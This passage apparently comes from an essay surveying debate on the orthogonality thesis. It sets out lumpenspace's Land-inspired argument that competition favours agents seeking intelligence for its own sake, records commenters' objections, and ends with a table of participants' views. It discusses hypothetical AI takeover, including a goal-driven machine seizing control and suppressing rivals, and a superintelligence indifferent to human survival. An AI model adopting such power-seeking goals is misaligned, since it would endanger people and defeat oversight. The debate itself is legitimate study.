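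Lumpenspace's argument comes from the philosopher Nick Land. According to Taylor's *Book Review Xenosystems*, Land calls the drive to reflect and improve oneself, including one's values, the "Will-to-Think". Land thinks an agent that refuses to do this is choosing stupidity and will probably lose to one that does. Lumpenspace concludes that if competing agents converge on anything, it will be the pursuit of greater intelligence for its own sake.

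He thinks a paperclip maximizer would be at a disadvantage because each time its understanding of the world changed, it would have to work out again what a paperclip was, while a rival that pursued only intelligence and power would not. Christiano thought a 5 per cent handicap wouldn't matter much in a single race between AI projects. But if the paperclip maximizer fell 5 per cent further behind its rival in each round of competition, after 100 rounds it would have only about 0.6 per cent of its rival's resources (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006).

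However, the machine could avoid most of this disadvantage by not defining a paperclip exactly until it had won. In the meantime, it would gather resources and improve itself, as its rival would. Lumpenspace replies that competition tests whether an agent's motives hold up as it reflects and learns, and that a goal pursued for its own sake may hold up better than one pursued for the sake of paperclips. He doesn't measure the difference. One commenter pointed out that "more intelligence" isn't a precise goal either, since there are endless ways to become more intelligent. Another noted that ants do very well without much intelligence, and that a world of programs that use few resources and copy quickly might favour something similar.

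Lumpenspace thinks human history supports him, because our ancestors' drives to explore and gain status have produced rockets and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. This shows that goals can broaden as intelligence grows, but they don't seem to have broadened towards intelligence for its own sake, since most people still prefer ordinary pleasures like food to studying category theory.

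He calls the possibility that one AI wins before competition can change it "the real crux". A machine with a foolish goal might take control of everything and then prevent rivals from arising. He thinks it probably couldn't stop reasoning even then, because keeping power would take constant thought. But it could do that thinking for the sake of paperclips. He says he would change his mind if, for example, more capable models kept exactly the goals their training gave them even as their picture of the world changed, or if agents with rigid goals regularly beat agents that optimised for intelligence.

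One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's thesis, even in its strong form, is about how hard it would be to design a mind with a given goal from scratch. He thought it trivially false that competition would make every goal equally likely. If the strong form is about the difficulty of design, lumpenspace's argument doesn't refute it but does challenge anyone who treats a paperclip maximizer as a likely result of training.

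None of this should reassure people who hope a superintelligence would be kind. Lumpenspace says he isn't promising a future that is nice to us, and that a real superintelligence might not care at all whether we survive. A machine whose only goal was to become more intelligent would have as much use for the Earth's matter as a paperclip maximizer would.

### Five readings of the thesis

The table sorts the main participants by their views on five readings of the thesis. A few entries are inferences from their statements on related questions.

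| Reading | Who accepts it | Who rejects it | Who doubts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that is very good at reaching its goals could have almost any final goal. | Bostrom, Armstrong (with a few exceptions), Yudkowsky, Häggström, Müller and Cannon, lumpenspace | None of the people discussed here | Pearce, Taylor |
| This is still true if the agent can question its own goals. | Yudkowsky, Häggström (unless the Tall Order is true) | Müller and Cannon | Bentham's Bulldog |
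| This is still true if the agent fully understands suffering. | Yudkowsky | Pearce | Bentham's Bulldog |
| An agent with an odd goal is no harder to build, and no less efficient, than any other. | Yudkowsky (allowing for small differences) | Taylor, lumpenspace | Christiano, Beren |
| In practice, a machine's intelligence tells us nothing about its likely goals. | None of the people discussed here | Aaronson, Taylor, lumpenspace, Pearce (for biological minds) | The Effective Altruism Forum critic |
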